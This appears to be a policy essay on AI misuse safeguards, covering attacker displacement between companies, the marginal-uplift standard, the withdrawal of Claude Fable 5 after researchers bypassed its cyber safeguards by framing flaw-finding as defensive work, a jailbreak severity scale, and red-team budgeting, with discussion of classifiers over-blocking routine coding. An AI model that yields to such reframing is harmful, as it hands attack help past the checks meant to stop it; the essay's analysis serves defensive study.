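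Guru and colleagues faced this problem when they studied 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's data. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers were moving to riskier work but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The accounts are also not a random sample, because the researchers selected ones with enough detail to classify. Phishing became 8.6% less common over the same period, but it is unclear from the data whether phishers stopped, hid better or went to a competitor.

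The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers. If each account counted as one attacker, the Bangladeshi operation would count as 29, and a reseller account in the biology cases that served more than a dozen unrelated customers would count as one.

If companies shared more information, that would fix some of these faults. They already exchange tips about particular attackers. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse, and Anthropic then found the same kind of political campaign on Claude. Axios reports that OpenAI also recognised an actor in one of Anthropic's threat reports as one it had disrupted. A tip can show that an attacker used both companies' services, but not that a safeguard at one made the attacker switch to the other.

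To measure how many blocked attackers move to another company's models, companies would have to share the dates on which they changed their safeguards, monthly counts under common definitions, and estimates of how much misuse they miss. They could also compare records to find people banned by one company who turn up at another. Suppose 5% of the hackers banned by company A normally turn up at company B within three months, and the figure rises to 15% after A strengthens its safeguards. The extra ten percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of displacement to B, though probably too low, because some people would arrive under new identities that nobody could match.

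If researchers follow known attackers in this way, as Hsu and Apel did with terrorist groups, they avoid mistaking newcomers at company B for people company A turned away.

Data shared by AI companies would still miss much of the use of open-weight models. If misuse fell at every company that shared data, attackers might have given up or might be running models on their own computers. Firms that host open-weight models for customers could supply some of the missing counts. For models on private computers, investigators would need evidence from the attackers' side, such as seized machines or the logs that Cisco Talos collected. Those logs recorded both a refusal and the attacker's next move, a sequence no single AI company could have seen, but they come only from attackers who carelessly left them behind.

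## Judging a safeguard failure by what other tools already offer

If an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, he gains little by breaking a model's safeguards. Marginal uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. As a chance of success:

marginal uplift = chance with the jailbroken model − chance with the best alternative

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of breaking into a company's network with free software and a 30% chance with a jailbroken model. The marginal uplift is 29 percentage points. If an open-weight model would already give him a 28% chance, the uplift is only 2 points, even though the jailbroken model's answers are just as harmful. The jailbreak's attack success rate and the cost to break the safeguard would be the same in both cases.

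In June 2026, a disagreement over marginal uplift took one of the world's most capable AI models off the market.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies called officials.

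Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems but identified them when the researchers presented the task as ordinary defensive work. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

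On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models. According to Tom's Hardware, presidential adviser David Sacks said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A company source disputed this account, telling Axios that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat.

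Another official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), about 100 security professionals made a similar case in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting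 flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, which other models could match, while the official who spoke to Axios was worried about the model behind the safeguards, considering it more dangerous than any other. Amazon's test couldn't show whether the bypass gave real uplift, because weaker models could also find the flaws in its code. To learn that, someone would have to try the bypass on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability to find such flaws, but its announcement doesn't describe a test of that kind.

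### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the department let a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

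The new classifier probably achieved very little by the standard of marginal uplift, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The government may still have had good reason to act quickly on Thursday's report, before anyone had compared Fable 5 with other models. It is harder to justify keeping the model offline for more than two weeks after Anthropic made that comparison. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

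### Four classes of cyber request

After the models returned, Anthropic published the rules that its cyber classifiers are meant to follow.

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until it can limit access to known legitimate users |
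| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Looking for software flaws can fall into either of two classes, depending on marginal uplift. Anthropic wants to block the request if only Fable 5 can find the flaw, but if many models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. A request can therefore move from the high-risk class to the low-risk class when another company releases a better model.

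Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these its safety margin. To see how the margin protects against jailbreaks, suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and every harmful request should score at least 60. A jailbreak disguises requests so that they score 25 points too low.

| Classifier blocks scores of | Harmful request that deserves 70 but scores 45 | Harmless request that deserves 40, without a jailbreak |
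|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Gets through | Gets through |
| 30 or more | Blocked | Blocked |

With the lower threshold, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that should score from 30 to 54, all of which are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and in June it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that category. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and from universal ones.

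The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model, so testers are more likely to find harmless requests that the classifier should have blocked under its own rules, as Amazon may have done. A count of jailbreaks can therefore make a cautious developer look worse than one that never tried to block those requests.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that companies and governments can agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Its levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

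| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | Adds nothing to widely available tools |
| Breadth | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works within a try or two, with little skill in using AI | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret |

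Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a component that a vast amount of software used to record its activity. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month, when no other tool could, and another model finding it today, when every security scanner detects it. The scores below are invented to illustrate Anthropic's reasoning.

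| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 |
| **Result** | **Total of 10, a severe jailbreak** | **Level 0** |

The model's output is the same in both columns. Without the rule about zero gain, today's case would still total 6, and a developer might rush to fix a jailbreak that gives attackers no extra help. In 2021, assessors could also have raised the level because a single output, a hidden flaw in widely used software, was so dangerous.

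Under this rule, a jailbreak's score can depend heavily on whether the gain is exactly zero. A jailbreak that adds only slightly to existing tools could get a high total if it is broad, easy to use and public, but it would get level 0 if assessors decided that it added nothing. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass added nothing, so it would get level 0 however easy it was to use. Anthropic drafted the scale after that dispute and had an interest in the result, so an independent assessor should choose the tools for comparison.

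Log4Shell is also an easy example because attackers now have ways to find the flaw that they lacked in 2021, and defenders now know about it and can repair it. When another company releases a poorly guarded model, attackers gain another option but their targets remain as vulnerable as before. Both cases would score zero on the scale.

### What developers may do when competitors are less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic apply similar reasoning to their safeguards as a whole. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that the company's models pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

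| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Risk from the whole industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution |
| What the company must do | Confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment | Publish how its models compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to promote regulation |
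| Limits | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's | Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's clause sets firmer limits on how far it can lower its safeguards, while Anthropic's calls for more disclosure and approval. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the competitor's safeguards. If the competitor has almost none, OpenAI could keep slightly better ones and still meet that condition. The main limit on OpenAI would then be the condition about overall risk.

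Anthropic's written policy used to be stricter. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The company replaced this approach in February 2026. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions always allowed the company to revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones.

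The current policy still has commitments that don't depend on competitors having weak safeguards. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to delay its work as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, so comparisons with competitors can raise standards as well as lower them.

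Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company published it. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. The wording of OpenAI's clause may change again, since OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

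### How small uplifts become large ones

Reasoning from marginal uplift can fail when several developers use it at once. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Without AI, 5 would succeed, and with access to at least one weakly guarded model, 40 would. Companies A and B both offer such a model. If everyone blocked by one company switches to the other, neither company can prevent any attacks by improving its safeguards alone. Each can truthfully report a marginal uplift of zero, although the two models together add 35 successful attacks.

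A good substitute tool reduces a company's marginal uplift to zero only if every blocked attacker switches to it. If some give up instead, the company's safeguards still prevent attacks.

The standard of comparison also rises with every weak release. Suppose free tools give a novice a 5% chance of success, and a poorly guarded model raises it to 8%. Its developer considers the 3-point increase acceptable. The next developer compares its model with that one and adds another 3 points. After ten such releases, the novice's chance is 35%, although no developer added more than 3 points. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk might not prevent this, because each release could meet the condition.

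A developer can even raise the standard with its own models. Of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to reproduce Amazon's exploit demonstration, five were its own. The other three came from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the comparison would have held without Anthropic's models. But if a company's older models were the only substitutes, it could justify weak safeguards on a new model by pointing to the weak safeguards it had chosen earlier.

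A fixed standard of comparison prevents the baseline from rising as other companies release better models. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Another company's release in 2026 would not change the answer. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

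A developer needs both standards. The moving one helps it decide which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one that gives attackers nothing they can't get from other tools prevents little harm today. The fixed standard shows whether help with a particular harm has become too easy to get across the industry, which would be a shared problem even if no single company could reduce the risk alone.

It also matters whether the substitute is permanent. A competitor can strengthen a closed model's safeguards or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. If a developer lowers its safeguards because a competitor's have lapsed, attackers could still have an easy option after the competitor fixes the problem.

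### What needless blocking costs defenders

The best argument for judging safeguards by marginal uplift is that blocking harmless or widely available help also harms people. Moussouris had warned that nobody could fix the reported behaviour without making the model worse at defence, because repairing code requires finding its flaws. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that Anthropic's more sensitive classifier proved her right. Debugging is everyday defensive work, and a defender whose request triggers the classifier gets help from a weaker model. Large organisations may get access to Mythos 5, but most organisations that need help will never qualify.

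She also thinks other American developers will now block too much because they fear similar export controls. Attackers can use foreign and open-weight models instead. If she is right, a safeguard with no marginal benefit could shift the balance towards attackers, because it slows only people who keep using the guarded model.

Moussouris is close to the defenders whose interests she argues for, but Anthropic's admission about false alarms supports her main point. How much the false alarms hinder defenders is less certain, since Anthropic's announcement doesn't include how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. Her argument is stronger for ordinary flaws than for the complex ones that only the best models can find. She would keep some safeguards and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

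Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting access obstructs good uses as well as bad ones and becomes less feasible as the number of developers of advanced AI grows. They recommend that society put more effort into adapting to AI.

### Buying time with strong safeguards

A safeguard can be worthwhile even if other models will eventually make it useless. Dangerous abilities appear in the most advanced models before they spread to widely available ones, and society can use the time in between to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

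The buffer is temporary because an ability gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can, within a couple of years, run on a good gaming chip. Permanently preventing everyone from gaining a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would require controls that became more invasive and less effective over time.

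Suppose a leading model can find a new class of serious software flaws in January, and open-weight models match it in July. If companies start repairing their systems in January and need nine months, attackers will have three months to exploit the flaws. Developers could close that gap by delaying the spread of the ability until October. They could also predict the ability three months before it arrived, so repairs could start earlier. Toner supports both approaches.

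The official who wanted Fable 5 locked until the government had hardened its defences made a similar argument, but for a delay of only a few weeks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also describes a temporary "defender's window" in which defenders should find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities. Either delay helps only if defenders use it. Blocking Fable 5 for everyone also stopped defenders from using it to prepare, whereas giving trusted organisations access to Mythos 5 let them start preparing while most attackers had to wait.

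The adaptation buffer and marginal uplift usually lead to the same conclusion about how strongly to guard a particular ability. While only one guarded model has the ability, a jailbreak could give attackers a great deal of new help, and a strong safeguard gives defenders time to adapt. As freely available models gain the ability, the safeguard protects less and the burden on legitimate users matters more. Anthropic's rule for software flaws follows this pattern. It blocks the search for flaws that other models can't find and is meant to allow much of the rest.

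The right time to relax a safeguard also depends on how long preparation takes. For biological threats, Toner suggests better screening of synthetic DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of this would take far longer than repairing a software flaw, so a few extra months of protection may not be enough. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare.

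## How to divide red-team effort between harm domains

Skilled red-teamers are scarce, so a developer has to choose which safeguards they attack first. To find where an hour of their work would prevent the most harm, the developer has to estimate how many people attack each domain, how much damage those people could do, and how much a fix would hinder them. These estimates are mostly guesses, so it makes sense to test every domain briefly before testing any in depth.

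### A procedure

1. List every harm domain and every way of reaching the model, and treat each pair as a separate thing to test.
2. For each pair, estimate how many people will seek harmful help, how much damage a success would do, and how much the model adds to their other tools.
3. Probe every pair with cheap automated attacks to estimate the current cost to break.
4. Spend the remaining hours where an hour removes the most expected harm.
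5. Fix what the testers found.
6. Retest every pair, including those that nobody changed.
7. Repeat when a new model, a new attack or new evidence about attackers changes the estimates.

Each pair of harm domain and way of access needs its own row because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. Eight domains and five ways of access make 40 pairs, which is more than a handful of experts can cover, though a program can.

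Testers need written scoring rules before they start. Oathout and colleagues score each conversation on what the user asked for and on how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. Their graders judge the request before they read the reply, because a harmless reply makes a request look innocent. They measure help by what the user would still have to do. Working code helps more than an explanation of an attack because the user no longer has to write the code and only has to aim it at a target. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Scale AI built these rules for cyber, but a developer could write similar ones for fraud and then compare findings across the two domains.

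Step 4 depends on a simple product:

value of an hour = remaining expected harm × share of it that the hour removes

Suppose the remaining expected harm is 1,000 units in biology and 200 in fraud. The biology safeguards are already strong, so an hour of testing and fixing removes only 2% of the remaining harm, or 20 units. An hour on fraud removes 30%, or 60 units. The next hour should go to fraud, even though a biological attack would be far worse. After a few hours the easy fraud weaknesses will be fixed, and biology may become the better choice.

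Red-teaming doesn't make users safer until engineers fix the weaknesses it finds. AI Frontiers reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee that they will act. A developer should therefore budget engineers' time for fixes as well as testers' time. If its engineers can fix ten weaknesses a month and its testers already find thirty, more testing will mostly add to the backlog of unfixed weaknesses.

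### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has three units of effort, each perhaps a month of one team's testing and fixing. At first every attack succeeds. Each unit spent on a domain divides an attack's chance of success there by e, about 2.72, so one unit leaves a 37% chance, two leave 14% and three leave 5%.

| Harm domain | Attackers | Damage per success | Expected harm with no effort |
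|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cyber | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Fraud | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 |

If x is the number of units spent on a domain:

expected harm = attackers × damage per success × e⁻ˣ

We first assume that attackers keep their aims, so a blocked fraudster never turns to hacking. Each unit of effort removes the same share of a domain's remaining harm, so the next effort should always go where the most harm remains. The developer starts with biology, where it takes 0.69 units to reduce harm from 1,000 to 500, level with cyber. Reducing both to 200, level with fraud, takes another 0.92 units each. The remaining 0.47 units are split equally among the three domains. In total, biology gets 1.77 units, cyber 1.07 and fraud 0.16, leaving about 171 units of harm in each.

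If a single attacker instead chooses the domain where one attempt has the highest expected damage, the number of people in each domain no longer matters. With no red-team effort, the expected damage per attempt is 1,000 for biology, 10 for cyber and 0.1 for fraud. The attacker will choose biology until its expected damage falls to 10, which would take 4.6 units of effort. With only three units, any effort spent on cyber or fraud is wasted.

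| Units for biology, cyber, fraud | Total expected harm if attackers keep their aims | Expected damage per attempt if one attacker seeks the worst opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77, 1.07, 0.16 | 512 | 171 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 625 | 368 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 750 | 50 |
| 2.4, 0.6, 0 | 565 | 91 |

Putting all red-team effort into biology is the worst of these splits under one assumption and the best under the other. The last row is a compromise for a developer who doesn't know which assumption is right. It raises total harm by about 10% compared with the best split for fixed aims, but nearly halves the damage a determined attacker could expect to do.

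Real attackers are probably a mixture. Shan and Zhuang's *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (2013) criticises earlier homeland security models for assuming that terrorists always act strategically, and models attackers who are only partly strategic. If Adam Gleave is right that people who attack in different domains mostly want different things, a developer should give more weight to the column for fixed aims.

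### How fragile the answer is

The best split depends heavily on the number of biological attackers, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The next table varies only that number and assumes that attackers don't change their aims. A value of 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance that anyone attempts a biological attack.

| Biological attackers | Best split | Harm with the best split | Harm with the split for one attacker | Harm with an equal split |
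|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23, 1.84, 0.93 | 238 | 359 | 294 |
| 1 | 1.77, 1.07, 0.16 | 512 | 512 | 625 |
| 10 | 3, 0, 0 | 1,198 | 2,049 | 3,936 |

The share of red-team effort that should go to biology ranges from almost none in the top row to all of it in the bottom row. If the developer plans for a figure of 1 and the true figure is 0.1, its calculated split does worse than an equal one.

Underestimating the number of attackers does more harm than overestimating it. Planning for one attacker when the true figure is 0.1 adds 121 units of harm, while planning for one when the true figure is 10 adds 851. A developer who is very unsure of the number should therefore shift effort towards the domain where a successful attack would do the most damage.

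Better information about attackers can be worth as much as more testing. Suppose 0.1 and 10 are equally likely. If the developer has to divide its effort without knowing which is right, the best split leaves an average of 909 units of harm. If it could find out first, the average would be 718. To get the same improvement from extra testing and fixing, it would have to increase its budget by 0.6 units, or a fifth. Threat reports, account monitoring and interviews with investigators help narrow such estimates, so some of the red-team budget might be better spent on them.

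### Attackers who watch the defence

The case of the single attacker comes from game theory. In older models, called Blotto games, two sides divide their forces among several fronts at the same time, and the solutions are often very complicated. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, points out that a state usually allocates at least some of its defences before a terrorist decides where to strike. A game with that order of moves, called a Stackelberg game, always has a very simple solution.

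AI misuse fits this order of moves fairly well. An attacker can see which requests the model refuses and can learn from forums and public leaderboards where other people got past the safeguards, even though he can't see how the developer divides its red-team hours.

The defender in these models often doesn't know what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model of this problem in plain language. In it, the attacker multiplies the value he places on each target by the chance that an attack on it will succeed, then attacks the target with the highest result. The defender knows only how likely the attacker is to hold various preferences. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) later published a paper with the same main title.

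This uncertainty is a reason to spread the effort. In earlier models, defenders generally did best by concentrating on a few targets. Bier objects that nobody would spend a country's whole security budget on smallpox, because attackers might have no access to the virus or might fear it would spread to their own communities. The same argument applies to a developer considering red-teaming only for biological harm.

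Uneven safeguards are not a reason to divide red-team effort equally between harm domains. Congress guaranteed every American state 0.75% of one terrorism-preparedness fund, regardless of the state's risk. An official in a rural county in Washington state complained that the county had received equipment it would never use and Seattle needed. In Bier's model, leaving a low-value target undefended is often best.

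A target can also be too secure. If one target is almost impossible to attack, the attacker may turn to another where he would do more damage. A developer that made help with explosives very hard to get but left its chemical safeguards weak might push a violent group towards chemical weapons. Bier even suggests that occasional small attacks could be a sign of a successful defence.

Separate defenders each gain by pushing the attacker towards the others, so in the model they spend more in total than a single defender would and get a worse result. The same could happen inside an AI company if the biology, cyber and fraud teams each answer only for their own domain. One person should therefore control the whole red-team budget and be responsible for harm in every domain.

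Defending targets one by one also stops being worthwhile when there are very many of them and none stands out. In that case, Bier recommends making attacks harder in general. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses how a defender should divide money between guarding individual sites and measures that protect all of them, such as border defence and intelligence. Fraud consists of thousands of slightly different schemes, so a developer may do better to improve account checks and monitoring than to have testers try each scheme. Those general defences need red-teaming too, and a weakness in them affects every domain.

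Bier and her colleagues also found that a defender does better if its allocation is public. A defender may want to steer attackers as well as deter them, so this finding need not conflict with the example of the American car trackers, which worked because they were hidden. A developer should publicise strong biology safeguards if the people those safeguards turn away would do less damage elsewhere.

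The model leaves out some real attackers, such as hackers who enjoy the challenge of attacking the most secure systems. The attacker in the worked example also cares only about average damage. When all three units of red-team effort go to biology, he prefers a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage to a cyberattack certain to do 10. Someone who dreads failure might choose the cyberattack. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, cite studies in which terrorist groups are averse to risk in this way, and warn that defenders can go wrong by ignoring it.

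### Cheap screening before expert time

A developer can identify weak domains without experts. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, random attacks revealed almost the same weak domains as an experienced red-teamer's attacks. The red-teamer's advantage was generally largest in domains where the random attacks already did well.

The random search was also cheap. Judging by its average costs per jailbreak, FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for all five domains together. An expert working for a few weeks would probably cost more.

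Brief tests of many attacks are more efficient than long tests of a few. Timm and colleagues estimated how an attacker's cost would change with the number of requests he first tries each attack on. Their estimates are medians across the five domains.

| Requests in the first screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test of every attack) | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
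| 8 | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

A developer looking for weaknesses in its own safeguards faces the same trade-off. Just three requests per attack are enough to screen out most of the attacks that don't work, and further requests mainly raise the cost.

Low-effort screening can't rank domains with strong safeguards, because it finds no universal jailbreaks in any of them. Where a successful attack would be catastrophic, that result is a reason to bring in experts who adapt their attacks to the model's replies, since the UK AI Security Institute's specialists have broken every system they tested. It may be a good reason to stop testing a domain if little is at stake.

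Expert findings can improve later screening. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each successful jailbreak into a reusable template and adding it to future tests. The expert then needs to find a weakness only once, and a program can check for it in all other domains and new models.

### A floor for every domain

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which requires that easily found combinations of common jailbreaks not work reliably, is useful as a floor. A developer can first bring every domain to the point where low-effort automated attacks fail, then calculate where the next hour of red-teaming would do the most good. Timm and colleagues think this is practical because weaknesses that are easy to find automatically are also easy to patch.

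In the worked example, a floor on the effort devoted to each domain raises expected harm only slightly and protects against bad estimates. If the developer must devote at least half a unit to each domain, the best split becomes 1.60, 0.90 and 0.50, and total expected harm rises from 512 to 527, or about 3%. But if there turn out to be 10,000 fraudsters instead of 2,000, the split with the floor leaves 1,012 units of harm, compared with 1,195 for the split without it.

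A developer that meets the Minimal Standard may still have weak safeguards. The standard covers only weapons and cyberattack, so a developer would have to set its own minimum requirements for fraud, harassment and child safety. Its tests use only attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies, and only in direct chat. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because attackers use them that way. FAR.AI says the standard doesn't guarantee security and plans to revise it as attacks and defences change.

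Strong safeguards also take time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results in their test to more than a year of repeated improvement by Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that reaches the floor in a few weeks shouldn't expect to match those results with a few more weeks of work.

### Where bug bounties send outside testers

Outside researchers do testing that a developer doesn't have to staff, but its bug bounty rules largely determine what they test. AI Frontiers found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's grading on criteria they can't see.

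Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 works very differently. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, because Anthropic opened the channel after the government acted against Fable 5. That explanation is plausible, though secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons than for many software flaws.

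Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Rich Barton-Cooper, one of the article's two writers, emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The other writer is Adam Gleave, whose organisation tests models for developers. Both therefore have an interest in better reporting channels, but their description of the rules is easy to check.

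A developer can't use bounty reports to judge which domains are weak. If it pays for biology jailbreaks but has no channel for reporting fraud jailbreaks, it will receive many reports about biology and few about fraud, however strong its safeguards are in each domain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product or type of attack. A developer could also adjust the rewards as its own screening reveals new weak points, paying most where another finding would reduce expected harm the most.

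### Holding back a release

A developer can also delay a model until its safeguards are ready. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the essay's passage on a pause in releasing new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, so it pushed back some launches to improve them.

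Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, according to a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This widely reported delay may make the next model safer in those ways, but it does little about weak fraud or cyber filters on models people already use.

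According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over concerns about its capabilities in a single domain, cyber. But a delay protects against harm in every domain, including those nobody has tested, so it is attractive when a developer has little idea where a new model is weak.

The worked example can be used to estimate roughly how much harm a delay prevents. Suppose its figures are for one year and the three units of effort take six weeks. Harm is 1,700 units a year without that work and 512 with it, so releasing the model six weeks early would add at most about 137 units. The developer can weigh that against what legitimate users would lose by waiting. The delay prevents less harm if attackers can get similar help from another model in the meantime, and more if one early attack could do irreversible damage.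 A delay with no extra testing or fixing only postpones the harm.

### What developers disclose about their own split

No major developer appears to publish how it divides red-team hours between harm domains, though companies do announce how many people they move to safety work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from developing frontier models to alignment projects.

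These are large commitments, but neither figure shows how many people test safeguards against misuse, or how many of them work on fraud. The closest thing to a published split is a statement of priorities, such as OpenAI's decision to put biology first in its testing. According to Johnson, Anthropic also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, among the outside evaluators now working inside the company. That suggests biology gets expert attention, but it doesn't show how much.

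A developer could disclose how it divides red-team effort without helping attackers. For each domain, it could publish the expert hours, the number of automated attempts, how many serious weaknesses testers found, and how long engineers took to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse publish similar statistics for each model. Breaking these statistics down by domain would let outsiders see whether few findings reflect strong safeguards or a lack of testing.

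### How the division goes wrong

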